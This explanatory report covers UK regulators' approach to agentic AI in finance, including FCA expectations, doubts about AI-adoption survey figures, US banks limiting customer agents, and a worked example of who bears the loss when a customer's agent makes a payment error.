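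The government also proposed a shared record of AI incidents and near misses that does not name the firms. If one lender found that an update made its tool misread payslips, other lenders could check their own tools the same week. The record would work best if more firms were looking for such faults.

In the plan, the government also cited the joint survey's 2024 figure of about 75% for AI adoption in financial services, and noted that an update was coming. The same paragraph gave a figure of 21% for the financial and real estate sectors, from an early 2025 survey by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The inclusion of real estate explains some of the gap, and so does firm size, because large firms in the department's survey were more than twice as likely as small ones to use AI. But the gap is so wide that the 75% figure is very unlikely to describe the typical UK financial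 business, and the same doubt applies to the 2026 figure of 86%.

### What does the FCA expect of companies that offer AI agents?

On 24 November 2026, four weeks after the survey came out, the FCA published its expectations for agentic AI, which apply to financial firms, technology companies and social media platforms. The FCA was already talking to companies that planned to offer personal AI agents to UK consumers, according to *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026).

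Whether such a company needs the FCA's permission depends on what its agent does. Suppose a start-up offers an agent that lists the savings accounts with the highest interest rates. It may not need permission while the agent only gives information. If a later version opens an account and moves £5,000 into it, the start-up has to work out which of those steps the law regulates, even if it calls itself a technology provider. The FCA warned that some products will need authorisation at launch and others will need it later, so it intends to keep assessing how they change.

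Information is harder to distinguish from advice when an agent knows a lot about its user. A general statement that fixed-rate mortgages protect people from rising rates is information, but it could look more like advice if the agent has read the customer's payslips and knows that her current deal ends in March. The FCA acknowledged that such personal context can complicate the legal questions.

Financial firms remain responsible for the agents they use, including those from suppliers. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and how they would control it in real time, including under stress. The survey's four levels of autonomy are a reasonable start on describing how much autonomy a system has, but a firm could select "constrained execution"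 without being able to stop its agent during a busy period.

The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who use their own AI agents. A bank should consider how it would recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed the agent to do and how the customer would get help if something went wrong. The FCA let firms decide whether to accept payments that an agent orders, and told them to consider the liabilities they might take on.

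*FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported on 30 November the FCA's view that AI agents need clear limits to protect consumers. The FCA also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology companies, but has not set a date.

### Did the survey prompt any of this?

There is no clear sign that the 2026 survey prompted any of these steps. The committee's report, the replies to it, the Mills Review and the Adoption Plan all came out before the questionnaire closed. The FCA published its examples of good and poor practice a week before the survey results, and was already collecting them from firms in July.

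The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices for responsible AI adoption also grew out of earlier work. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, chairs the board, which had published reports on AI in 2017, 2024 and 2025. Breeden wrote in April that the board was already making such practices a priority for the year. The board can't impose rules on a UK bank, so its practices will matter most if the PRA and the FCA use them in their supervision.

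The FCA set out its expectations on agents after the survey, and firms' answers, which it had received by the end of July, may have influenced them. But it had other reasons to write them, including its talks with companies that wanted to launch personal agents. It and the UK's other digital regulators had also issued a joint statement on personal agents in October.

The regulators' concerns may have influenced the survey's questions more than the survey influenced the regulators. Breeden wrote in the letter that the FPC had asked the Bank and the FCA for more work on agentic AI in payments and financial markets. Three months after the letter, the Bank and the FCA asked firms in the questionnaire whether they used agents to initiate payments and execute trades.

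### Who pays when a customer's own agent makes a mistake?

The survey's figures on agents cover only those that firms deploy, so a bank could report none and still receive instructions from thousands of its customers' agents. Some large American banks have decided not to accept them.

In October, Citigroup and Bank of America joined JPMorgan Chase in limiting AI agents' access to customers' accounts, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, though customers can let certain services read their account information. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and will keep its restrictions while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reports that by 20 November,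 major US banks were telling customers that they, not the bank, would be responsible if an agent was hacked or made a mistake.

The banks have good reason to worry about errors and fraud, but they also have deposits to protect. US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle money to accounts that pay more. A customer with £10,000 in an account paying 1% would earn £300 more a year at 4%. If agents moved that much for each of a million customers, their bank could lose £10 billion in deposits. A rule that keeps agents out protects customers from some losses, but it also means they miss out on some interest.

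Suppose a UK customer asks her AI agent to book a hotel room for one night at £90. The agent books ten nights by mistake and pays £900 from her bank account. The booking is non-refundable and the hotel has done nothing wrong, so somebody has to bear a loss of £810.

Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must normally refund a payment that its customer did not authorise. Her right to a refund therefore depends largely on whether she authorised this payment when she asked the agent to book a room.

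| What the customer had arranged | Who might bear the £810 | Why |
|---|---|---|
| She let the agent spend whatever it thought best | The customer, unless she can recover it from the agent's maker | She gave the agent the power to make this payment |
| She told her bank to refuse any agent payment over £100, and it agreed | The bank | It made a payment that it had agreed to refuse |
| She told the agent to spend at most £100, but the bank didn't know | The customer, the bank or the agent's maker | The instruction looked valid to the bank, but she had not agreed to the amount |

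The third arrangement is the hardest to judge. The bank could argue that she authorised what the agent did by giving it access to her account. She could reply that she had agreed to only £100. If she won, the bank would refund her and might then try to recover the money from the agent's maker. If the bank won, she would have to pursue the maker herself, whose terms might exclude responsibility for mistakes.

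If the FCA has authorised the maker, she may be able to take her complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers. Otherwise, she might have to go to court over £810, and many people would give up instead.

A UK bank could warn its customers, as the American banks have, but it would still owe any refund the law requires. It could refuse all payments made by agents, which the FCA's expectations seem to allow. That would prevent this loss, but it would also block the many bookings that agents get right.

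The UK government acknowledged in its plan that firms face significant uncertainty about liability and consent when agents make payments. It recommended a "trust framework" with three parts: rules on who is accountable, a standard way to identify agents, and technical standards for checking that an instruction is genuine. If those standards also required the instruction to include the customer's spending limit, her bank would have seen the £100 limit and refused the £900 payment. The rules on accountability would then matter mainly for mistakes within the limit, such as booking a £90 room in the wrong city.

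The government wants industry to develop the practical standards first, with new legislation where appropriate. It expects to address the framework through a Treasury consultation on payment services. Until the liability rules are settled, a bank that accepts payments from AI agents can't be sure which of the agents' mistakes it will have to pay for.
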